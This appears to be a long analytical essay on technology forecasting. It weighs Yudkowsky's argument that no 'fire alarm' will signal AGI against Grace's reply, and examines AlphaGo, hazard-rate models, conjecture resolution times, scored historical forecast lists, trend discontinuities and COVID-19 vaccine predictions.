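Rival teams were also using neural networks. Programmers began trying them on Go in late 2014, and Facebook's program rose by two or three grades in the few months before DeepMind's announcement. The idea that closed the gap was public more than a year before AlphaGo beat Lee, but hardly anyone outside DeepMind knew how far its large team had developed it.

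Silver and colleagues described the win over Fan Hui as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". When the paper came out, Yudkowsky wrote that computer Go had broken its trend by at least a decade. The paper, however, compared the win with people's expectations, not with the trend. Fan's professional rank of 2 dan is about 6⅔ dan on computer-go.info's scale, and the straight-line trend from 1997 had passed that level about a year before he lost. By that measure, only the win over Lee came early. Nobody had systematically surveyed experts on Go, so Brundage called the claim that they all thought a win was far off "cherry-picked". Progress looks slower still over a longer period. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* puts the climb from beginner to superhuman play at more than thirty years.

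Published measurements also helped outsiders forecast the match with Lee. DeepMind's paper showed how AlphaGo's strength rose as it used more graphics chips. Brundage extended that relationship to the longer thinking time the match would allow, and found that the extra computing alone might bring AlphaGo up to Lee's level. He concluded it had a very good chance of winning.

### Yudkowsky's case against waiting

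Yudkowsky wrote his essay in reply to people who said that AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on its safety. He argues that they are in effect waiting for some later event to show that AGI is near. He borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien ship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately, and anyone who proposed to wait would need a schedule showing what to do and when.

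He argues that no useful warning will come. He first claims that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before. He suspects that the best forecasters of the past said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" at both distances, and he thinks confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. Coulom fits this description, but Yamashita made a forecast five years ahead that was accurate to within a year. He used the measured strength of programs, which does not depend on whether anyone can see how to improve them. Yamashita's method may not work for AGI, which has no agreed scale like the ranks in Go.

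Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge gives him a further reason for doubt. To know that AGI is decades away, he writes, someone would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and people outside the leading project will always overestimate how many are missing. For about three months after October 2015, everyone outside DeepMind's circle who believed that no program could beat a professional was out of date. That delay was short compared with the Wrights' years of secrecy. Bowling made a good forecast without inside knowledge, so an outsider can sometimes allow for what other people might know.

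In the month the essay appeared, DeepMind gave a good example of Yudkowsky's point about improving tools. AlphaGo Zero, a new version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, beat the original by 100 games to none after three days of training, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). It also used less computing power. In under two years, a result that had required a huge cluster and millions of positions from human games had become comparatively easy for DeepMind.

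Frontier work also always feels hard to the people doing it. Laboratories don't pay experts to do what a student could do in a week, so the experts spend their days struggling with systems that barely work. They will struggle in much the same way however close AGI is, so Yudkowsky concludes that their difficulty is not evidence about when it will arrive. He compares their position to Rutherford's in 1933, when splitting atoms was slow and laborious. The comparison is fair up to a point, but difficulty is sometimes informative. Engineers have struggled with fusion power for seventy years because the problem itself is hard.

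Yudkowsky lists the conditions that prominent researchers had given for believing AGI was close. They would have to see how to build it with current tools, stop finding their own work difficult, or encounter an AI whose intelligence still impressed them in ways they could not explain. He argues that none of these will happen until AGI is built or almost built, so they would give little or no warning.

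### The two-year question

Yudkowsky's bluntest claim is that most long-term forecasts of AGI, whether optimistic or pessimistic, do not come from any model of how the field will progress. His main evidence is an exchange at a conference. After a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them from the audience to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years.

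After a silence, two of the panellists gave tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a program has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen posed the same kind of problem in 1960. Guessing gives a score of 50 percent. The panellist who gave this answer said that the best recent result was between 50 and 60 percent and that no technique would reach 80 or 90 percent within two years.

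A few months later researchers reported a large improvement, though the result was still below 80 percent, and Yudkowsky suggested that the panellist might be getting nervous. The two-year forecast still seems to have held, since the best published scores were only a little above 70 percent at the start of 2019. By the end of that year a language model had passed 90 percent, so the same forecast over three years would have been wrong, even though it came from an expert who had thought hard about a specific task.

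Yudkowsky cares more about the panellists' silence. He argues that researchers who know what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to list things that will be impossible in two. But he asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, which is harder to name than just any impossible thing. Someone can be sure that a child will not run a marathon this year without knowing the shortest distance the child cannot run. The panellists could likewise have been very confident that AGI would not arrive within two years and still have struggled to say exactly where the limit lay. Their silence shows that they were unsure about the near future of their field, which is a reason to doubt a narrow range of dates for AGI, but they may still have had reasons for thinking AGI was distant.

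Yudkowsky also cites a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers estimated when machines would outperform people. Those asked about all tasks gave a median of 44 years, and those asked about all occupations gave 121. He thinks such gaps appear when people have to estimate something they cannot estimate and so say what sounds respectable. Readers of the essay pointed out a more mundane explanation. The researchers in the occupations group had first dated the automation of four particular jobs, and then of a job they expected to last especially long. To be consistent, they had to date the automation of all jobs even later. The gap still suggests that their answers were not very firm, since a few preliminary questions should not change a well-founded forecast by 77 years.

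### Does a solution feel close before it comes?

Yudkowsky's claim about how distance feels is a psychological one, and he supports it only with history. The nearest experiments are about puzzles. In 1987 the psychologists Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe gave people problems to solve and asked them every 15 seconds how "warm" they felt, meaning how close they thought they were to the answer. Some were routine problems, such as algebra. Others were insight problems, which people usually solve by suddenly seeing them in a different way. A classic example asks how a prisoner escaped from a tower with a rope half as long as he needed, by dividing it in half and tying the halves together. (He split it lengthwise.)

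People's ratings of how close they felt to the answer rose steadily on the routine problems, but stayed fairly flat on the insight problems until just before they solved them. People could also predict beforehand which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight problems, and they were too confident about both. Other people's success rate was a better guide to how someone would do than that person's own prediction. Metcalfe had found earlier that when people felt increasingly close to solving an insight problem, the answer they then gave was more likely to be wrong.

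These results support Yudkowsky for one kind of problem but contradict him for the other, and later studies found a less clear difference between the two kinds. In 1990 Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people sets of three words, some of which could all be linked to a fourth word. Even when people could not find the fourth word, they identified the solvable sets more often than chance, so they had some sense of being on the right track. In 2016 Mikael Hedne, Elisabeth Norman and Metcalfe asked 51 people to work out how magic tricks were done. Participants were more confident in solutions that had come to them by insight, but their warmth ratings beforehand did not differ between those solutions and the others.

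A puzzle that takes a few minutes only loosely resembles a research field. The participants know that an answer exists, which Wilbur Wright and Szilard did not, and this should make it easier to feel close to one. But they work alone and have nothing to measure, while researchers in a field usually have many problems to solve and can compare partial results over years. Some breakthroughs also change from one type to the other. Before December 1938 nobody could have felt that nuclear energy was getting closer, because the missing step was a discovery that no one had imagined. By 1942 the physicists in Chicago could see their progress, as people solving an equation can, because they were measuring the multiplication factor as it rose towards 1.

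The experiments therefore make it plausible that discoverers will have little warning of a breakthrough that depends on one unexpected idea. They are not evidence that this is true of progress in general, and Go is a counterexample. The flat feeling can also be reasonable, as it is for someone rolling a die until it lands on a particular number.

### Smoke in the waiting room

The other half of Yudkowsky's argument is about how people respond to signs of danger. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room, then let in what looked like smoke through a vent. When a student was alone, 75 percent reported it. When three students were together, somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups, even though the smoke became thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, 10 percent reported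 it.

If each student in the groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference between the expected and actual results.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. Each person sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. He thinks a fire alarm solves this problem. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He expects AI to produce many warning signs but no alarm, because people will always be able to dispute what a particular advance means.

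His example is AlphaGo. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, he writes, people mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. AlphaGo seemed to him a more important sign, because its methods were fairly general. But nobody has watched a thousand civilisations develop AI and counted the years between mastering Go and reaching AGI, so anyone could reasonably reply that Go had turned out to be easy too.

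He also proposes a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They should imagine that they give AGI a 50 percent chance within some number of years, that everyone else gives the same figure, and that everyone agrees on the right response. If they would then feel comfortable acting, fear of standing out was stopping them, since the probability has not changed. He advises people who plan to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they can think of now, and to publish it even if it is bad. He warns that they will otherwise get into the habit of putting the work off.

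Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation of their experiment, that people who see others relaxed may fail to recognise the danger. Students who stayed in the room tended to say afterwards that they had not thought it was smoke. If they were telling the truth, they needed better evidence more than permission to leave. But their reports can't settle the question, because someone who stayed because they were embarrassed to leave would have good reason to say the same thing.

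### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who leads the surveys of AI researchers, agrees with about half of the essay. She accepts that fear of looking foolish, which she calls "fear shame", makes people less cautious, and she does not predict an alarm for AGI. But she denies that people need one. She thinks they usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking up early. In her view, fear of embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it.

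Grace begins with real fire alarms, which do not work as well as the analogy requires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay their bills. Two films and one disaster are not much evidence, and she is unsure how well supported that explanation of the deaths is, but they do show that an alarm doesn't always stop people from following the behaviour of those around them.

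When alarms do work, she argues, it is often for other reasons. They wake people who are asleep, they make an unbearable noise, and in a school or dormitory someone in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. An alarm also gives nervous people something to point to besides their own judgment. People worried about AI already have evidence they can use this way. Citing a survey in which the median researcher gives a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction is less embarrassing than saying that AI seems frightening.

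One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people leave when they hear a fire alarm because they have practised doing so since childhood. This suggests that an alarm is something people build. Somebody decided in advance how much smoke should set it off and what everyone should do, when doing so did not look like panic. Grace concludes that institutions should write cautious rules early and from a distance. She also suggests, not very seriously, sirens in every building that would sound when AI reached a chosen level. Yudkowsky may be right that no event will ever be convincing by itself, but his argument does not rule out a threshold that people agree on beforehand.

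Grace's other evidence is historical. Biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, after a few of them had raised concerns that other scientists opposed to the end. Bans on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer followed a 1976 report by the National Academy of Sciences, but only because a few people had already been worried enough to investigate. She knows of no single moment in either case when worrying became acceptable to everyone. Even after Hiroshima, which the whole world noticed at once, the people in most danger did not respond immediately. Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

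A critic of Grace's reply objected that her examples do not show that people coordinate well before a disaster, and that the response to Covid-19 suggests the opposite. The objection has some merit, because Grace chose her examples from memory, and the ozone layer and recombinant DNA are cases in which caution succeeded. Her examples may be no more representative than the famous failures of forecasting. But they disprove the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, that without an alarm people must either act on their present uncertainty or wait until it is too late.

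Yudkowsky and Grace also give different advice. Yudkowsky wants people to start work on AI safety now, because he thinks they will never feel more certain than they do today. Grace replies that the lack of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act, just as the lack of an event proving the Earth round would not have been a reason to believe it was round. She advises people who have judged that nothing needs doing to look at the evidence again, allow for the pressure to seem unconcerned, and keep looking as the evidence changes. Her advice depends on useful evidence appearing before AGI arrives. In Go, the ratings provided such evidence. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay worked on applications of AI and expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did. This reader did not dispute that there would be no fire alarm, but thought that some research already under way was probably relevant to safety. On that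 view, safety work could begin without settling when AGI would arrive.

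## Chance, selection and the record of scored forecasts

Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need twenty rolls, and should still expect to need twenty more just before the roll that ends the game. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who led a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made this point in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms. He added that he could foresee that his last estimate would be too high but could do nothing about it, and that this is what uncertainty looks like.

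If breakthroughs arrive at random, like a 1 on the roll of a die, a sensible person could have reasonably predicted in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, even though the Wrights flew in 1903. The famous misses would then be the result of chance and a selection effect, because people remember the striking cases and forget the rest. Testing this explanation requires a model of how often such misses should happen and a fair count of how often they do.

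### A hundred technologies at 2 percent a year

The constant-hazard model needs only one number, the hazard rate h, which is the chance that something arrives in the next year if it has not arrived yet. To find the chance of arrival within t years, divide the period into n short steps, each with a chance of ht/n. The chance that nothing arrives in any of them is (1 − ht/n)^n, which approaches e^(−ht) as the steps get shorter. Therefore:

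P(arrival within t years) = 1 − e^(−ht)

The average wait is 1/h and the median is about 0.69/h. The time already waited doesn't change how much longer the wait is likely to be. After a wait of s years, the chance of waiting at least another t years is e^(−h(s+t)) divided by e^(−hs), which is e^(−ht), the same as at the start.

Suppose 100 technologies each have a hazard of 2 percent a year, which makes the average wait fifty years. The formula implies that about four will arrive within two years and about ten within five, while about fourteen will still be missing after a century. An expert who gave fifty years as the average wait for each technology would be right, but a historian could still fill a chapter with the four that arrived within two years or the fourteen that took more than a century.

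Experts seem even worse when they are judged by what they said shortly before a technology arrived. Under this model, the correct average wait is still fifty years when a technology is two years away, so every breakthrough, including one that took a century, seems decades off shortly before it happens. A fair test starts from the date of the forecast and counts how many of the technologies that experts then called fifty years away arrived within two years. If the forecasts were accurate, about four in a hundred would arrive that soon, while twenty would show that the experts were too pessimistic.

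Garrabrant's point weakens the stories as evidence that experts are bad at judging how far away a technology is, but it gives no reason to expect a warning. If AGI has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, the last year before it arrives will feel no different, as Yudkowsky said.

### When the chance changes

One reader objected to Garrabrant that AI is unlike a die because people can study it and learn more about what will happen. The objection has merit where researchers can measure something that affects the hazard, as the physicists in Chicago did with the multiplication factor. Flight must have had a higher hazard in 1900 than in 1800 because engines had become much lighter. A rate estimated from the whole century's failures would have been too low for 1900.

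Mathematics recently went through a change of this kind. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls the summer of 2025 an inflection point in what AI could do, and reports that models, working with varying independence, later solved over half the problems in a test called First Proof. More people are also trying to solve problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service contractor and became one of the most prolific commenters on Thomas Bloom's website of open problems. In 2024 he took six months off work to do mathematics, partly because language models were becoming so capable. Because more people are now working with better tools, a hazard estimated from earlier decades is out of date.

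The expected wait can also grow as years pass without success. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard of 10 percent a year, or hard, with a hazard of 1 percent. The expected wait is 55 years. After twenty such years, forecasters have learned that the technology is probably hard. The chance that it is easy has dropped to 14 percent, and the expected remaining wait has risen to 87 years. A goal that keeps receding, as fusion power has, therefore does not prove that its forecasters were foolish.

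### How little "decades" can tell a listener

How much to trust an expert who says a technology is "decades" away depends on how much more often experts say this of distant technologies than of near ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 technologies will arrive within five years, and that experts say "decades" for 80 of those (80 percent) and for 855 of the other 900 (95 percent). Of the 935 technologies that experts call distant, 80 are near. Hearing an expert say "decades" therefore lowers the probability of arrival within five years only slightly, from 10 percent to 8.6 percent.

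If the experts had said "decades" about only 20 of the near technologies, the figure would be 2.3 percent, and their opinion would be very useful. In the original example, the unusual expert who says "soon" deserves attention, because 20 of the 65 technologies that experts call close are close. This holds only while false promises are rare. In the century before the Wrights, they were so common that a forecast of "soon" was as uninformative as one of "decades".

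The famous cases can't supply the two rates in this calculation. *Failures in technology forecasting* (Michael Aird, 2020) examined the stories about Rutherford, Fermi and the Wrights as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord had used them. Aird guessed that people had looked for expert mistakes and found four. They would be almost as likely to find four if experts were right 99 percent of the time as if experts were right 1 percent of the time. A thousand forecasts would include ten mistakes in the first case and 990 in the second, and either is enough. But if experts were right 99 percent of the time, the chance that four forecasts picked at random would all be wrong is one in a hundred million.

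Aird thought the cases had some value, since they refute the belief that experts are almost certainly right. But Yudkowsky, Ord and Stuart Russell had all used the same few cases, which Aird took as weak evidence that clear examples are hard to find.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' historical research, replied that even hand-picked cases are informative if the pool is small. If there have been only about 100 important technological advances, and flight and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2 percent took nearly the whole world by surprise. This is a sensible way to get a minimum from a biased sample, and 2 percent is not negligible if the next surprise could be dangerous. But chance alone would produce at least that many surprises, since in the constant-hazard example above, 4 percent of technologies arrive within two years of being forecast as fifty years away.

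Another commenter complained that a determined critic can always find a reason not to count a failed prediction, such as that Fermi gave no date, that Wilbur Wright was in low spirits, or that Rutherford may have been hiding something. The commenter doubted that these predictions were any more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. The complaint is a good one, and the remedy is to set the scoring rules before looking at the outcomes.

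### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Conjectures are convenient for testing the model because each one has a date, and so does its proof or disproof. In a 2010 New Scientist article, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate that P versus NP had about a 50 percent chance of being solved by 2024. (P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly find every answer that it can quickly check.) A reader pointed out that counting only solved problems leaves out the ones that are taking longest.

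In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) used Wikipedia's list of conjectures to estimate how long proofs take. They could date 144 conjectures, of which 60 were solved and 84 were still open in January 2012. A model that gave each open conjecture a constant 1 percent chance of being solved each year fitted reasonably well, and it implies an average wait of 100 years. But three other families of curves fitted about as well, and they concluded only that they could not reject the simple model. They thought the data were too sparse and the conditions too changeable for a firmer conclusion.

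The main problem was that the number of new conjectures had risen by about 2 percent a year, roughly in step with the world's population, so most of those on the list were fairly young. Hisano and Sornette wrote that this growth "essentially hides the true distribution". The list also seemed to omit many conjectures that mathematicians had settled within a few years or decades, since a conjecture usually has to stay unsolved for a long time to become famous. Wikipedia's list therefore favours slow cases, which is the opposite of the bias in collections of bad predictions.

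AI Impacts repeated the exercise with another set of conjectures from Wikipedia, collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a standard method to account for conjectures that are still open. For each age, it calculates the share of conjectures still open at that age that mathematicians then resolved. A conjecture from 1990 that was still open in 2020 counts as open for thirty years and then drops out of the calculation, so nobody has to guess when it will be resolved. The results closely fitted a constant yearly chance of resolution, with a half-life of 117 years.

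A half-life is a median, so it is not directly comparable to Hisano and Sornette's average. A half-life of 117 years means an average wait of about 169 years and a hazard of 0.6 percent a year. Hisano and Sornette's hazard of 1 percent a year means a half-life of 69 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.7, which is fairly close for such rough data. The Riemann hypothesis went 167 years without a proof, which is long but not extraordinary under either estimate, since between 19 and 37 percent of conjectures would last that long.

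A good fit does not prove that each conjecture's hazard is constant. Easy conjectures are solved first, so the hazard among those that remain should fall with age, but the growing number of mathematicians should raise it. These two effects may roughly cancel. The fit still counts against the idea that an old problem must be due for a solution, because in neither data set did a century of waiting make a solution noticeably more likely.

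Hisano and Sornette ended with a forecast of a 41 percent chance that somebody would solve P versus NP by 2024. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but 41 percent is exactly what a constant hazard of 1 percent a year gives over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the same hazard gives only 11 percent for the remaining 12. A model in which past waiting doesn't matter is easy to misuse by counting years that have already passed. Nobody had solved the problem by the end of 2024.

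### Scored lists of old forecasts

A few researchers have checked every forecast on a list, which avoids choosing only the embarrassing ones. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were as accurate as predictions of change. The period includes most of the famous dismissals of flight and atomic energy, but Wise's result suggests that people who expected change had no better record overall.

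The best-known list, published in 1967 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, named 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges grade each one on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). An item counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better. The judges gave very high grades to the business use of computers and television broadcasts direct from satellites, and very low grades to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

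In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 45 percent of the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's main list came true. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of such estimates, which could mean several things. But they also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range extends to a probability of 83 percent, so they must have considered the forecasts on the main list even more likely. On this reading, they were extremely overconfident. Muehlhauser also warns that many items were vague, and that there is nothing to compare the score with because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same list.

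Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, against fewer than half in every other field. He attributes this to computing's long record, by 1967, of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters needed only to assume would continue. The economist John Kay similarly argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone who projected the pace of 1966 forward would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics.

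Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, and that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones and short horizons more accurate than long ones. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the year it named, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, and longer ones only 14 percent.

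The rule behind those low scores is so strict that even a forecaster who knew a technology's exact hazard would usually fail it if that hazard were constant. If the forecaster named the average wait, the chance of arrival between 0.7 and 1.3 times that wait would be e^(−0.7) − e^(−1.3), or 22 percent, and no other choice of year would do noticeably better. The long-range forecasts scored below 22 percent, but the short-range ones scored above it, so the short-range forecasters must have known something about timing that a constant hazard leaves out.

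Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much more favourable result. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in or around 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts and could give part marks. A technology counted if any country had a tested system, offered one for sale or was using one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Of the forecasts, 81 percent earned at least half marks and 89 percent pointed to a promising line of research. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65, the same divide that Albright found.

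| Study | Forecasts | Test | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges' average grade | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts up to 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts 11 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
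| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by about 2020 | Working system anywhere, part marks allowed | 76% |

The gap between 14 and 76 percent is probably due more to the tests than to the forecasters. A weapon forecast in 1996 for 2020 and on sale by 2005 counts as a success for Kott and Perconti, but would be a failure under Fye and colleagues' rule because it came eight years before the window opened in 2013. Kott and Perconti also threw out statements too vague to assess. However, they made their test harder on forecasters by changing statements that a technology might be possible if some research went well into plain statements that it would exist.

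Whether a technology counts as having failed to appear also depends on the test. Kay points out that automated grocery shops were feasible in 1998 but people did not want them. A judge would pass that forecast if the test were whether the shops could exist, but fail it if the test were whether they are common.

### Do the errors lean early or late?

Most of the errors in these lists are technologies that people expected too soon. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts that forecasts are generally too optimistic, but he notes real exceptions, such as mobile phones and computers, which did better than some of their inventors expected. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) covers five decades of American forecasts and found some that were too optimistic and others that were too cautious.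 Forecasters in the 1980s expected too much of systems for integrating factories, and the internet later spread through industry much faster than forecasters in the 1990s expected.

But the scored lists are selected too. They consist almost entirely of things somebody expected, so they can reveal many false alarms but very few surprises, and a technology nobody predicted cannot lower anyone's score. Kott and Perconti admit that this may be the most serious limitation of their study and of the field, and they point out that a country can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. Under their test, a forecast also gets full marks if the technology arrived fifteen years early. Collections of famous bad predictions have the opposite problem because they contain only surprises.

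The lists support only the conclusion that when forecasters say a named technology will exist by a certain date, they are more often too early than too late, except in computing. They don't show how often experts dismiss something that is about to arrive. To find that out, someone would have to list technologies without looking at the forecasts, then search for what experts had said about each. Kokotajlo suggested that AI Impacts already had something close to this list.

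### AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps

The list came from a project on whether progress in AI is likely to leap ahead of its trend. AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have caused a leap, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It then looked for ways to measure them and for historical data, and ended up with 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the brightness of lamps.

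AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity was 600 five years ago and had been growing by two a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. A jump of 100 years or more counts as large. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

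AI Impacts found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. Only ten of these events caused large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. These jumps occurred about once every thousand years per trend, so someone watching all 38 might see one about every 26 years. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to jump, and regards its figures as something like an upper limit for technology in general. The judgments were also partly subjective. The Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was accelerating towards a limit.

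The Wright brothers' first flight is not among the ten. The airspeed record begins with their machine, so there was no earlier trend for the flight to break. Between 1903 and 1976 the record contains only one jump of more than ten years, which a British jet made in 1956 and which was worth 19 years. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also compares the Wrights' machine with ships. The machine's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count even as a small jump.

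Flight broke the trend in Atlantic crossing speeds in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the ocean at about four times the record speed of a liner. Aircraft had been getting steadily faster for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the crossing record until one could fly far enough, so the jump was large.

Nuclear weapons caused a much larger jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. In 1945 they reached about 4,500 times its power, which AI Impacts equates to some 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. For their cost, however, the first bombs were not clearly better than ordinary explosives. Grace lists several possible explanations for the jump: the physics was new, the spending was huge, a chain reaction needs a critical mass, and by the time people understood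 that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a vast scale.

A jump is often followed by faster growth. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should not assume that growth will return to its old rate.

Surprises and breaks in a trend don't always coincide, though. The first aeroplane surprised almost everyone but broke no trend that AI Impacts measured. In 1957 the intercontinental missile made it possible to deliver weapons across the Atlantic dozens of times faster, but Grace thinks that people could have predicted it. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and any ballistic missile with the range to cross the ocean has to travel at thousands of miles an hour. An advance in superconductors, materials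 that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, both broke a trend and surprised physicists. They had understood the 1957 theory of superconductivity to rule it out at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, and the record temperature had been rising by less than half a degree a year. In 1987 researchers found a superconductor that worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

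## Vaccines, protein structures and contest mathematics, 2020 to 2025

Most of the famous forecasting failures are remarks that were quoted afterwards and gave no probabilities. In the 2020s researchers began asking experts and practised forecasters for date ranges and probabilities, and kept the answers whether or not they proved accurate. Such records exist for COVID-19 vaccines and contest mathematics. Protein structure prediction has no recorded probabilities, but scientists have run a blind test of it every two years since 1994.

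### The vaccine experts of June 2020

In late June 2020, a team led from McGill University asked 72 vaccine specialists when a COVID-19 vaccine would be ready. The 28 who replied had a median of 25 years' experience with vaccines (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, 2020). Twenty worked in universities, and twenty were based in Canada. Each gave a best guess and the soonest and latest dates for three milestones in the United States or Canada. The table compares their typical answers, from Kish's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020), with what happened.

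| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| Vaccine available to those at highest risk | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

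The first two milestones came before the typical "soonest" date, and the third came at about that date. An error of three to five months is small compared with Wilbur Wright's fifty years, but the experts were forecasting over a much shorter period. They expected people at high risk to wait about nine more months for a vaccine, but the wait was less than six.

*Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the experts had been too pessimistic. The public had been too pessimistic as well: about 2,000 Americans and Canadians answered the same questions that summer, and their median dates for a publicly available vaccine were August and September 2021, slightly sooner than the experts' date. American officials, who had been saying early 2021, came closest. Like the promoters of machine translation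 and driverless cars, they were talking up their own project, but they also knew how much the government was about to spend on it.

McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, collected full probability forecasts in the summer of 2020. Their group included ten experts and eleven people from the top 1 percent of forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In June the group gave a 12 percent chance that a vaccine would prove at least 70 percent effective by 10 December 2020, and its median date was August 2021. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was about 90 percent effective.

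The group did better at forecasting approval. In June its median date for approval in the United States or the European Union was May 2021, and it gave an 80 percent chance to a date between November 2020 and August 2022. Approval came in December 2020, earlier than the median but within that range. By September the group's median date for an American emergency authorisation was January 2021, one month later than the actual date.

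The forecasters also underestimated how well the vaccine would work. In August they gave even odds that a vaccine authorised for emergency use would be less than 50 percent effective. Pfizer's was 95 percent effective. The forecasters had expected vaccines made from pieces of viral protein to work better than the newer vaccines Pfizer and Moderna were testing, which were made from genetic material.

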